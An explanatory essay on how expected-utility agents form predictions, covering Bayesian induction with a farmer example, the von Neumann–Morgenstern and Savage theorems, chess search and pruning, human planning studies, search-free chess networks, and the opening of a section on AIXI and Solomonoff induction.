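# How expected-utility agents predict the consequences of their actions

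## What an expected-utility agent must work out before it acts

An expected-utility agent is a decision-maker, human or artificial, that chooses the action with the highest expected utility. To find an action's expected utility, the agent lists the action's possible outcomes, multiplies the probability of each by a number for how much it wants that outcome, and adds up the products. Economists and philosophers have long used this rule as their main standard of rational choice under uncertainty, and many designers of artificial agents start from it.

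Four terms go into the definition. An *action* is something the agent can do now. An *outcome* is one way things may turn out, in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about. The *probability* of outcome o given action a, P(o | a), is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the agent expects o if it does a. The *utility* of an outcome, U(o), is a number for how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an action is then

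EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

where Σₒ means "add up over all the outcomes".

Using the formula takes three kinds of work. Prediction means finding P(o | a) for every action and outcome, and the part of an agent that does this is its predictor, or world model. Evaluation means finding U(o) for every outcome. Search means working through the available actions, including sequences of actions, to find the best one. Search is hard because the possibilities multiply quickly. If each day has two possible actions and two kinds of weather, there are four possibilities for tomorrow and over a million for the next ten days.

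Standard accounts of expected utility represent belief with a probability function and desire with a separate utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists the two functions as separate components of the theory. The online textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the same two functions and leaves the computation they require to a chapter on bounded rationality. This separation is mathematical and doesn't settle whether a working agent needs a distinct part that makes predictions. That question is harder than it looks, partly because expected-utility theory doesn't explain where the probabilities come from.

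### When to harvest

Suppose a farmer with a nearly ripe crop sees clouds on the horizon one evening. Harvesting now has utility 60 for her, whether or not it rains. Waiting a day has utility 100 if it stays dry and 20 if it rains. She has records of ten earlier evenings that looked like this one, and rain followed seven of them.

Seven out of ten is a fact about the past, and she needs a probability for tomorrow. One way to get it is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. If something has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the probability of its happening next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2). The effect is the same as if she had seen one rainy and one dry evening before her records began, so a short run of one kind of weather never makes her certain. Here the rule gives (7 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 2/3 for rain, which leaves 1/3 for a dry day:

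EU(wait) = 1/3 × 100 + 2/3 × 20 = 46.7

EU(harvest now) = 60

She harvests. If rain had followed only two of the ten evenings, Laplace's rule would give a probability of rain of (2 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 1/4, waiting would be worth 3/4 × 100 + 1/4 × 20 = 80, and she would wait. Her utilities and options are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from her inductive inference, the step from what she has observed to what she has not.

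If p is the probability of rain, waiting is worth 100 − 80p, which equals 60 when p is 1/2. So the farmer only needs to know whether p is above or below 1/2.

The calculation assumes that her choice has no effect on the rain. The choice does affect the outcome, since a crop in the barn can't get wet, but she can use the same p for either choice. In many other decisions, the choice changes the probabilities she needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a smoker who enjoys smoking and is deciding whether to quit. How long she will live matters to the decision, and smoking shortens lives. If she used the same probability of reaching eighty for both options, she would leave out the main reason to quit. The formula therefore uses P(o | a) rather than P(o), though philosophers disagree about what "given a" should mean when a choice is evidence for something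 it does not cause.

### Bayes's rule, and where Laplace's rule comes from

Laplace's rule may look like an arbitrary correction to the raw frequency. In fact it follows from Bayes's rule together with an assumption about what the farmer believed before she had any records. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, Bayes's rule is

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

P(h) is the prior, the probability she gave the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(e | h) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. P(e) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all her hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Replacing P(h) with P(h | e) once she is certain of e is called conditionalisation.

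In a simple case, the farmer has two hypotheses: rain follows 70% of evenings like this one, or it follows 30%. She gives each a prior of 1/2. After she sees one such evening followed by rain, the probability of the 70% hypothesis rises to (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7. To predict rain after the next such evening, she averages the two rates, weighted by the hypotheses' new probabilities, which gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, up from 0.5 before the evidence.

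To get Laplace's rule, replace the two hypotheses with every possible chance of rain θ between 0 and 1, and spread the prior evenly over them. If the chance is θ, the probability of a particular record with s rainy evenings out of n is θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Averaging θ over the updated probabilities gives

∫ θˢ⁺¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dθ ÷ ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dθ = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For seven rainy evenings out of ten they come to 8!·3!/12! and 7!·3!/11!, and the ratio is 8/12, the same 2/3 as before.

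So the farmer's 2/3 depends not only on her records but also on the even prior and on her treating the evenings as independent trials with one fixed chance of rain. It also depends on her judgement, made before any arithmetic, about which past evenings were similar to this one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a dangerous summit. Even with comprehensive weather statistics for the region, the mountaineer must judge how far to trust the data collection and whether the figures apply to that day.

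Looking for evidence is also an action that the agent must evaluate, and Bayes's rule lets it calculate what the evidence would be worth before it has it. If the farmer, at p = 2/3, could consult a perfect forecast, she would wait if it predicted a dry day and harvest if it predicted rain. Her expected utility would be 1/3 × 100 + 2/3 × 60 = 73.3. That is 13.3 more than she can expect without the forecast, so she should consult it if doing so would reduce her utility by less than 13.3. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximiser who conditionalises will always seek free evidence that may bear on the decision.

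### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The example relies on the assumptions that the farmer should maximise expected utility and that numbers like 60 and 20 mean something. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt with both in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944).

They began with preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability attached to each. They then laid down four conditions on those preferences:

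- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if B is at least as good as A, that stays true when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery C.

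The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for a temperature scale.

This gives the farmer's numbers a meaning. If we rescale her utilities so that the dry crop is 1 and the rained-on crop is 0, harvesting now is (60 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 1/2. This means she is indifferent between harvesting now and a lottery with an even chance of the best crop and the worst, which is why her break-even probability of rain is also 1/2. A ranking of the three outcomes would not be enough to determine her choice. If harvesting now had utility 30 instead of 60, the ranking would be the same, but at p = 2/3 she would wait.

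Not everyone accepts the conditions. The best-known objection to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with 33 chances in 100 of $2,500, 66 chances of $2,400 and one chance of nothing. When the 66 chances of $2,400 are removed from both options, many of the same people switch and prefer 33 chances of $2,500 to 34 chances of $2,400. This switch violates independence, because the same chances of the same amount were removed from both options. Some decision theorists respond by redescribing the outcomes, so that getting nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 counts as worse than simply getting nothing. Others give up independence and build theories with weaker conditions.

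That dispute is about how to combine probabilities with utilities. It doesn't concern the probabilities themselves, because they are given in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries. Economists call a choice with given probabilities a choice under risk. The farmer faces a choice under uncertainty, where the agent has to consult its own beliefs.

### What Savage proved

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first appeared in 1954, did without the printed probabilities. Leonard Savage's starting point was a set of *states*, meaning features of the world that the agent is uncertain about and cannot control, such as rain or no rain. An act assigns an outcome to each state. Waiting, for instance, assigns the ruined crop to rain and the good crop to no rain. Savage then put conditions on the agent's preferences between acts, and proved that any agent who meets them ranks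 acts by

U(f) = Σₛ P(s) × u(f(s))

where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. The probability function P is unique, and the utility function u is unique up to zero point and unit.

Preferences between bets can determine an agent's beliefs. If the farmer can win the same prize by betting on either rain or dry weather tomorrow, and she prefers to bet on rain, she must think rain more likely. Her probability for rain can be measured by comparing rain with tosses of a coin that she regards as fair. If she would rather bet on rain than on heads, but would rather bet on at least one head in two tosses than on rain, her probability for rain lies between 1/2 and 3/4. Longer series of tosses narrow this range further.

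For this to work, the value of the prize must not depend on the weather. If the prize is a jug of lemonade, which is better on a hot day, a preference for betting on sunshine could come from her beliefs or from her taste in drinks. One of Savage's conditions rules such cases out, and the usual way to satisfy it is to include the weather in the outcome, as in "lemonade on a hot day". But Savage's theory also requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, and one of those assigns "lemonade on a hot day" to a cold day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a tension within the theory, and it does seem to be a real drawback of separating belief from desire so cleanly.

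A related difficulty arises when actions affect the states. Savage's central condition, the sure-thing principle, allows the agent to ignore any state in which two acts have the same outcome. That is reasonable only if the acts don't change how likely the states are. The smoker's lifespan therefore can't serve as a state, and the modeller has to find something that smoking doesn't affect, such as how her body would respond to it. To choose such states, the modeller must already know which things the agent believes are independent of her acts, but the theory was meant to extract the agent's beliefs.

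Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory avoids the problem by using probabilities conditional on the act, as in the formula for EU(a) above. But in his theory, preferences need not determine a unique probability function. Two functions can fit all of an agent's preferences and still differ on which of two propositions is more probable, so even a complete record of those preferences may not determine what the agent predicts.

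Both theorems also concern what can represent an agent's preferences. An agent that satisfies Savage's conditions chooses as though it had multiplied probabilities by utilities, but the proof does not require it to calculate either.

### Coherent farmers who disagree

Savage called personal probability "a good key, and the best yet known" to the applications of probability. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that it is personal because people differ in beliefs and temperament, so they may have different probabilities for the same event. The conditions guarantee that an agent has some probability function but don't determine which one. A further argument would be needed to show that the function fits the evidence.

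Two more farmers with the same crop, utilities and records as the first show how much room this leaves. The second farmer grew up in a dry valley, and her prior has the weight of twenty earlier evenings, two of them rainy, so her version of Laplace's rule is (s + 2)/(n + 20). The third believes that each season has exactly twenty evenings of this kind, that exactly eight of them bring rain, and that every order is equally likely. He therefore expects one fewer rainy evening in the rest of the season each time it rains.

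| Farmer | Rain on 7 of 10 evenings | Rain on 2 of 10 evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Even prior (Laplace) | P(rain) = 2/3; harvests | P(rain) = 1/4; waits |
| Dry-valley prior | P(rain) = 3/10; waits | P(rain) = 2/15; waits |
| Fixed quota | P(rain) = 1/10; waits | P(rain) = 6/10; harvests |

All three farmers conditionalise correctly on the same evidence and maximise expected utility, and none of them violates Savage's conditions. If rain keeps following 70% of such evenings, the dry-valley farmer's probability of rain will reach one half after forty of them, and from then on she will harvest. The quota farmer expects less rain the more of it he sees. If a ninth rainy evening arrives, he cannot update, because he gave it a prior probability of zero and Bayes's rule would have him divide by zero.

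The quota farmer reasons in the same way as a card player who counts the aces that have left the deck, and the card player is right to reason that way. If the farmer is mistaken, he is wrong about how weather works rather than irrational.

The first farmer might try to prove that to him by pointing out that, up to now, wet spells have tended to go with more rain. But that observation is also about the past, and using it to predict tomorrow assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is what she set out to prove. This is the problem of induction, which David Hume formulated in 1739. Hume argued that every attempt to justify inductive inference is circular, while granting that everyone makes such inferences and has to.

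Economists have identified the same gap. *Rationality of belief* argues that internal consistency is too weak a notion of rationality because it does not separate rational beliefs from irrational ones. According to a working-paper version, the Bayesian approach cannot describe how anyone arrives at a prior, because it starts from one and covers only how it is updated.

An agent that drops its prior and goes by the data alone has no basis for choosing among the many patterns that fit its records but disagree about the next case. Gilboa and Samuelson (2011), in *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference*, concluded that such agents are "doomed to ineffective learning". The agents they studied had no limits on memory or computing power, so a faster machine would not help. Whoever builds an expected-utility agent therefore has to make it favor some patterns over others, whether through Laplace's uniform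 prior over one unknown chance or something as broad as a prior over every computable hypothesis.

The three farmers all consider the same two possibilities, rain and no rain. Hammond (2026) points out that normative models usually assume a complete and correctly specified decision model, and proposes "enlivened" decision trees for situations where nobody can model in full detail how the tree of possibilities will grow. He regards this inability as a more severe limitation than having a mis-specified model. For example, a buyer might arrive that night and offer twice the usual price for standing crops. A farmer who had considered only whether it would rain would be unprepared for the offer, however carefully they had estimated the probability of rain.

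## Chess programs and human planners: search, evaluation and pruning

The rules of chess specify every legal move and the position it leads to, so no event outside the rules, such as the arrival of an unexpected buyer, can affect the game. A chess program can therefore look ahead without weather records, a prior or anything else the farmers needed. It still has to search through the possible moves and evaluate the resulting positions.

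A machine can play chess by working through the possible moves and replies one after another. Edgar Allan Poe missed this in the 1830s, when he argued that no machine could play the game. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue that introduces a theory of prediction, recounts his argument. Poe reasoned that gears can solve an algebra problem because each step follows necessarily from the last, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position, and neither does the opponent's reply. He was right that these alternatives are the hard part.

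### Shannon's design

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explained how in his 1950 paper *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. Every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, which we can score as 1, 0 and −1. To find what an earlier position s is worth, the program works backwards from the ends of the games:

- if the game is over, V(s) = U(s)
- if it is the program's turn, V(s) = max V(s′)
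- if it is the opponent's turn, V(s) = min V(s′)

where s′ runs over the positions one move on from s. This rule is called minimax, because the program maximises on its own turns and assumes that the opponent minimises on theirs. Chess is finite, so in principle the calculation would end, and it would give perfect play. But Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games, and no computer will ever get through them.

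Shannon proposed that a practical program stop after a few moves and score the positions reached, using a rule called a position evaluator. His evaluator gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, plus 200 for the king, so that losing it would outweigh everything else. It took off half a point for each badly placed pawn, added a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracted the opponent's total. If White has a rook against Black's bishop and pawn, and has five more legal moves, the position scores 5 − 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for White.

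The 1.5 roughly measures how well positions of this kind tend to turn out. It isn't a possible result of the game, which can only end in 1, 0 or −1. Players learned the values of the pieces from long experience, and Shannon described the half and the tenth as rough estimates of his own. So the evaluator contains an inductive inference, which the program uses in place of searching the rest of the game.

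Where the program stops searching also matters. Suppose the last move it considers is queen takes pawn. The evaluator adds a point, but the program misses the opponent's next move, which captures the queen. To avoid this, Shannon suggested evaluating only positions where no exchange is under way. Many later programs follow the main search with a small extra one, often limited to captures, until the position is quiet. Evaluating a position in these programs therefore involves some search.

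The computation needed for a search grows quickly with depth. *Alpha-beta pruning* (Cafiero, 2026) gives it as O(bᵈ), meaning that it grows like b multiplied by itself d times, where b is the number of moves in each position and d is the depth. An average chess position has about 35 legal moves. A hobby programmer's page, also titled *Alpha-Beta Pruning*, uses this to calculate that there are 1,225 positions at depth 2 and about 1.5 million at depth 4, which is only two moves by each side.

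### Alpha-beta pruning

A program can skip most of those positions and still choose the same move. In the small tree below, the program has three moves and the opponent has three replies to each. The numbers are the evaluator's scores, and the program examines them from left to right.

| Program's move | Scores after the three replies | Guaranteed score | Scores examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 8, 5 | 3 | 3, 8, 5 |
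| B | 2, 9, 10 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 7, 4, 1 | 1 | 7, 4, 1 |

Move A guarantees 3, because no reply by the opponent yields less. The first reply to B yields 2, so B can't guarantee more than 2. Since A already guarantees 3, the program can skip the other replies to B. The first two replies to C yield 7 and 4, so C could still be better than A, and only the third reply rules this out. If the program had looked at that reply first, it could have skipped the other two.

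The same reasoning works at any depth. The program carries two numbers through the tree: alpha, the best score it can already guarantee itself, and beta, the best score the opponent can already hold it to. UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), a university lecture, gives the procedure in a few lines of code. One function handles both players by reversing the sign of every score at each turn, since whatever is good for one is bad for the other. In the example, the program starts on move B with alpha at 3. For the opponent, this limit becomes −3, and the first reply is worth −2. Since −2 is at least −3, the function returns without examining any further replies.

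How much this saves depends on the order in which the program tries moves. With 35 moves in each position, a full tree four moves deep has 35⁴ = 1,500,625 final positions, or leaves. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 that alpha-beta examines only 2,449 of them if it always tries the best move first. Those leaves are enough to prove that the best score the program can guarantee is v. To show that it can get at least v, the program needs to examine one move of its own at each turn and all of the opponent's replies, which makes 1 × 35 × 1 × 35 = 1,225 leaves. To show that it can't get more than v, it needs to examine all of its own moves and one good reply to each, which makes another 1,225. The two sets share one leaf, so the total is 2,449.

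A program that could always put the best move first would not need to search. Real programs guess at the order, for example by trying captures early or by using the results of a shallower search to sort the moves for a deeper one. The hobby programmer's page says that alpha-beta typically removes 50 to 90% of the positions and lets a program search twice as deep in the same time. These two claims are inconsistent. With 35 moves in each position, removing 90% of the positions allows less than one extra level of depth. Doubling the depth requires something close to the best case, which removes 99.8% of the positions at depth 4.

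Arbital treats alpha-beta as one of the main advances between Shannon's paper and 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov. Faster hardware and a lot of work on the evaluator also helped.

### What minimax assumes about the opponent

The rules of chess determine how each move changes the board, but not which move the opponent will choose. Minimax assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. This is a reasonable policy in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because if the scores are right, the program will get at least its minimax score against any opponent.

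Minimax is not always the policy with the highest expected utility. If the scores in the table are utilities and the opponent picks replies at random, A is worth (3 + 8 + 5)/3 = 5.3 and B is worth (2 + 9 + 10)/3 = 7, so the program should play B. Alpha-beta skipped the 9 and the 10 that make B better, which does not change the choice of move against a perfect opponent but would lead to the wrong move here.

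An opponent in between finds the best reply with probability q and otherwise picks at random. B is then worth 7 − 5q and A is worth about 5.3 − 2.3q, so B is the better move as long as q is below 5/8. To judge whether q is that low, the program would need records of how this opponent, or similar ones, have played, and it would have to do the same kind of inference as the farmer with her ten evenings.

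### Adding chance

Backgammon has dice, and an agent outside a game has the weather. To handle them, the tree gets a third kind of position, a chance node, where neither player chooses. Its value is the average over what may happen, weighted by the probabilities:

V(s) = Σ P(s′) × V(s′)

With chance nodes, the evaluator has to get the distances between scores right as well as their order, just as the farmer needed more than a ranking of her three possible harvests. Minimax uses only the order, so replacing every score by its square root would not change its decision. With chance nodes, the same replacement could change the decision. For example, an even chance of 9 or 0 averages 4.5, which is better than a sure 4. After taking square roots, the gamble averages 1.5 and the sure option scores 2, so the sure option is now better.

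Pruning gets harder too. With minimax, one bad reply is enough to rule out a move, because the opponent can choose it. Dice don't choose, so a bad roll may be offset by a good one that the program has not examined yet. Bruce Ballard showed in 1983 how to prune such trees when utility has a known maximum. Suppose the maximum is 10 and the agent already has an option worth 6. It examines a gamble and finds a 0.5 chance of an outcome worth 1. Even if everything else in the gamble is worth 10, the total is at most

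0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5

and the agent can drop the gamble without looking further. If the best option so far were worth only 5, it would have to continue. Suppose the next outcome has probability 0.3 and is worth 8. The limit falls to 0.5 + 2.4 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.9, and the agent can stop there. In general, the agent adds up what it has examined, assumes the maximum for the rest, and cuts the option once this total can't beat the best alternative. Ballard also had a second method for games, which begins by looking at a single reply to each roll of the dice. One reply is enough to cap what that roll can be worth, and the caps are often much lower than the overall maximum.

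Without an upper limit on utility, the cut is never safe, because the unexamined half of the first gamble might be worth 12, which would make the gamble worth 6.5. Savage's conditions do imply that utility is bounded, as the decision theorist Peter Fishburn later pointed out. But the agent also needs a figure for the bound, and a cautiously high one doesn't help much. If the agent knew only that nothing is worth more than 100, the first gamble might still be worth 50.5.

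### Cutting branches that might matter

Chess programs also use forward pruning, which drops branches without proof that they are irrelevant. *Enhanced Forward Pruning* (Cao, 2019) discusses several methods. In null-move pruning, the program searches the position as if the side to move had passed, and to a shallower depth than usual. If that side still does so well that its opponent would never have allowed the position, the program cuts the branch. The reasoning is that if passing is good enough, some real move will be even better.

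This is nearly always true in chess, but in some endgames the player to move would be better off passing, because every legal move makes their position worse. A variant called verified null-move pruning runs a further search before accepting the result, and Cao credits it with fewer mistaken cuts. Multi-cut searches several moves at reduced depth and drops the branch if enough of them look too good for the opponent to have allowed the position. Programmers first used it only at positions where they expected a cut. According to Cao, also using it where they expected to examine every move produces trees of about the same size as combining multi-cut with the null move.

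These pruning methods rely on experience of what usually happens in chess, so the search, like the evaluator, now depends on inductive inferences. They tend to gain a program more wins than they lose it, because the program uses the time saved to search the remaining branches more deeply. But they are justified statistically, and a particular cut can be wrong.

An agent that faces chance can also save computation by ignoring very improbable branches, but this can lead to bad choices. Suppose one branch of an option has a probability of 0.001 and a utility of −10,000. Ignoring it raises the option's calculated expected utility by 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. If the result is 6, the true expected utility is −4, and the agent would do better to do nothing if that has a utility of 0. In general, ignoring branches with a total probability of ε changes the expected utility by at most ε × M, where M is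 the largest absolute utility among them. To know whether a small ε keeps the error small, the agent therefore needs some idea of M, which requires at least roughly evaluating the branches it hoped to ignore.

In an online discussion of utility functions for artificial agents, two participants disagreed about how to describe this kind of pruning. One, a software developer, argued that the search often *is* the utility function, because a simple chess program calculates a number for each move by recursion and then plays the move with the largest number. On this view, when the calculation involves probabilities, pruning improbable branches means computing that number less accurately. The other participant thought it best to distinguish the tree of possible futures from the utilities of those futures, and added that people assign utilities both to actions and to states of the world, and that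 a chess program's position evaluator assigns them to states.

To some extent they were talking about different numbers. The developer is right that EU(a), the expected utility of an action, comes out wrong if the −10,000 branch is missing. But U(o), the utility of the outcome on that branch, is still −10,000. The distinction helps a programmer find the error, because improving the evaluator won't help if the search never reaches the outcome.

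The developer also replied that, outside a game, an agent rarely reaches a final outcome it can simply score. It usually reaches a rough description of a future state, and working out how good that state is may take much more prediction. This seems right, and it is already true of Shannon's evaluator, whose 1.5 is a guess about the rest of the game. The tree and the utilities are easy to tell apart in theory, but the boundary between them depends on how far the agent has searched.

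One participant proposed that the agent compare two trees side by side instead of calculating a separate total for every action. The agent could leave out whatever the trees have in common and stop as soon as it is clear which option is better. If two options share nine tenths of their possible futures, the agent only has to evaluate the last tenth. Savage's sure-thing principle allows it to ignore the shared futures. Comparing the trees also avoids the bias that arises when the agent prunes one option more heavily than the other. The other participant objected that a difference between two options is hard to store and reuse, so the agent has to start comparing again when a third option comes along, whereas it can keep a total.

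### When more search is worth its cost

All of these methods raise the question of when to stop. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald answered it in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991) by treating each computation as an action with an expected utility of its own. A computation does nothing for an agent directly. It is valuable only because it may lead the agent to do something else, so its value is

expected utility of the action chosen after the computation − expected utility of the action it would choose now − cost of the time

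with both actions judged by what the agent expects its estimates to be after the computation.

Suppose an agent's best option is worth 6 and it estimates a rival option at 5. Searching further on the rival would raise that estimate to 9 with probability 0.2 and lower it to 4 with probability 0.8. The agent would switch and gain 3 if the estimate rose, and would otherwise keep its first choice. The search is therefore worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the agent should do it if the time it takes is worth less than that. A search that could only move the estimate to 5.5 or 4.5 would be worth nothing, however much more accurate it made the estimate, because the agent would keep its first choice either way.

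The calculation has the same form as the farmer's when she considered paying for a forecast, and it also takes time. An agent that worked out the exact value of every possible computation would never get to run any of them. So Russell and Wefald made simplifying assumptions, mainly that the agent considers each step as if it were the last before it acts. This can make the agent stop too early. Two steps of search might together reveal that the rival option is better when neither would do so alone, and the agent would then give each step a value of zero.

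The 0.2 also needs explaining, because a deeper chess search, unlike the farmer's weather forecast, provides no new information about the world. Its result follows from the rules and the position, so an agent that fully obeyed the laws of probability would already be certain of it. A real program isn't certain, and to decide whether to search further it has to predict the result of its own calculation. The natural way to do this is to record how often deeper searches have changed the estimates in similar positions. A program therefore has to learn from experience to use its time well, even though the rules of chess supply the result of every move.

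### How people prune

People plan with far less computing power than a chess program, and experiments show some of the shortcuts they take. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (2012), Quentin Huys and colleagues had volunteers learn a small maze of six states. Each state had two buttons, and each button always led to the same other state and brought the same gain or loss. Most gains and losses were modest, such as +20 or −20, but there were also gains of 140 and a large loss, set at 70, 100 or 140 depending on the volunteer's group. The volunteers then planned sequences of two to eight moves. They had already learned what every button did, so any mistakes probably came from the planning.

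The researchers compared mathematical models of how the volunteers might be planning. One model searched the whole tree, and another had a fixed probability of stopping at each step. A third, which was more likely to stop at a large loss than elsewhere, fitted the volunteers' choices better. People tended to stop exploring a sequence of moves as soon as it led to a large loss.

Pruning a path at a loss sometimes does no harm. But a path that begins with a loss of 70 and goes on to a gain of 140 is worth 70 overall, and someone who stops thinking at the loss will value it at −70. The volunteers kept pruning in this way even when it left them much worse off. Plain loss aversion, giving losses more weight than gains of the same size, didn't account for the pattern, because a loss-averse planner would still count the 140 at the end of the path.

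Alpha-beta drops a branch when nothing further along it can change the choice, whereas these volunteers dropped branches that had something unpleasant near the start. Their preferences therefore influenced which futures they examined. Huys and colleagues regarded this pruning as a reflex, like an animal freezing when it expects a shock. They also found that volunteers with more symptoms of low mood pruned more, although none were patients. This is a correlation among a few dozen people, and it doesn't show which causes which.

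Chess research long left open whether expertise makes people search further. In the 1930s and 1940s, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found that grandmasters chose better moves than weaker players without looking much deeper. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues returned to the question in *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay* (2023), using a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is small enough to model in detail, but its roughly 10¹⁶ positions still allow deep planning.

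"Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay" (van Opheusden et al., 2023) fits a model to each player's moves in a game where the goal is to get four pieces in a row. The model scores a position by features such as two or three pieces in a row, expands the most promising line first, and prunes moves that score well below the best. It also overlooks some features at random, as an inattentive player would. In a laboratory experiment, thirty people practised over five sessions, and their estimated planning depth increased. Estimated depth also rose with skill in more than ten million games played by over a million people on a mobile app. Better players overlooked fewer features too, so they evaluated positions more accurately as well as searching deeper.

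Nobody can observe planning depth directly, so these estimates depend on how good the model is. The researchers therefore checked the model against data they had not used to fit it, and it predicted moves, response times and eye movements, which makes the result fairly convincing for this game. It doesn't quite contradict de Groot, because he compared very strong players with strong ones, and the gains in depth may come mostly in the earlier stages of learning.

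### Chess without search

A program that evaluates moves well enough might not need to search. Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They had Stockfish, a leading chess engine that does search, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from ten million human games, which produced about fifteen billion examples. They trained a neural network with 270 million parameters to reproduce these estimates from the position and the move alone. During play, the network scores each legal move once, and the program picks the move with the highest score.

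On Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, the level of a strong grandmaster on that site. It couldn't have done this from memory, because most games soon reach positions that nobody has played before. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. The researchers suggested that humans often resign when they are losing, so the network doesn't have to play the part of the game that it handles worst. When it had several winning moves, it could switch between them without ever finishing the game. To prevent this, the researchers had Stockfish choose the move when all of the top moves appeared to be winning, so even this program was not entirely free of search.

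In a tournament run by its developers, the network did much better than the networks from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, when they also played without search. But AlphaZero with search finished roughly 200 rating points ahead of it, and Stockfish finished about 400 ahead. Under the usual rating formula, a player 400 points behind can expect to score about one point in eleven games.

In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers matched the DeepMind network with about a thirtieth of the computation, mainly by changing how their network represents the board. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), John Schultz and colleagues at DeepMind added search to a language model that could already evaluate chess moves, which made it considerably stronger. Learned evaluation can therefore replace a large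 amount of search, enough to beat almost any human at fast chess, but adding search has continued to improve play.

It is also hard to be sure that a network of this kind doesn't search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network inside Leela Chess Zero, another strong engine. They chose positions with one clearly best line of play and trained a probe, a small program that reads the network's internal activity, to predict the best move two turns ahead. It was right 92% of the time. Interfering with the activity on the squares involved in those later moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. These results suggest that the network does some looking ahead within a single evaluation, at least in positions like these, but they are weaker evidence for anything like a full tree search.

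The DeepMind program depended on search in another way as well. Stockfish had produced all of the training examples by searching, so the search had taken place before the game instead of during it. What the network learned was the result, a single number for each move that combines prediction, evaluation and search. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, that number is simply the expected utility of the move. (DeepMind's MuZero, by contrast, kept the search and learned the model that it searches with.)

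Predicting only the expected score becomes a problem when the agent's goals change. Suppose a player needs just a draw in the last round to win a tournament. One move leads to a certain draw, and another gives an even chance of winning or losing. A network that has learned to predict expected scores gives both moves a value of 0.5, although the first is certain to win the tournament and the second wins it only half the time. A program that searches using the rules of chess can assign the draw a utility of 1 and run the same search again.

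## AIXI: predictions drawn from every computable hypothesis

AIXI is a mathematical design for an agent that, unlike a chess program, starts without any rules and has to learn from experience what its actions do. Marcus Hutter introduced it in a 2000 paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, by combining two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, predicts data from an unknown source. Sequential decision theory finds the best series of actions when the probabilities are known. AIXI takes its probabilities from Solomonoff's theory and uses them to choose actions as sequential decision theory prescribes. No computer can run AIXI, but it clearly expresses the view that an agent is a predictor plus a maximiser.

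### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff's predictor reads a string of bits and gives a probability for the next bit. Almost any data can be written this way. The farmer's records become a string with a 1 for each rainy evening and a 0 for each dry one. A hypothesis is a computer program that prints such a string. The short program that prints 1 forever is the hypothesis that it rains every evening. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can imitate any other computer.

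A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long has a prior weight of 2^−ℓ(p), so each extra bit halves the weight. This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit. The prior probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs that print it:

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

where p runs over the programs whose output starts with x, leaving out any that only add unread bits to a shorter one. The probability that a 1 comes after x is then M(x1)/M(x). This is ordinary conditionalisation: programs that disagree with the data drop out, and the others keep their relative weights.

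Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, traces the method to Epicurus's principle of keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence and to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest. The mixture includes every hypothesis that fits and gives simpler ones more weight. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length of the shortest program that produces a given object.

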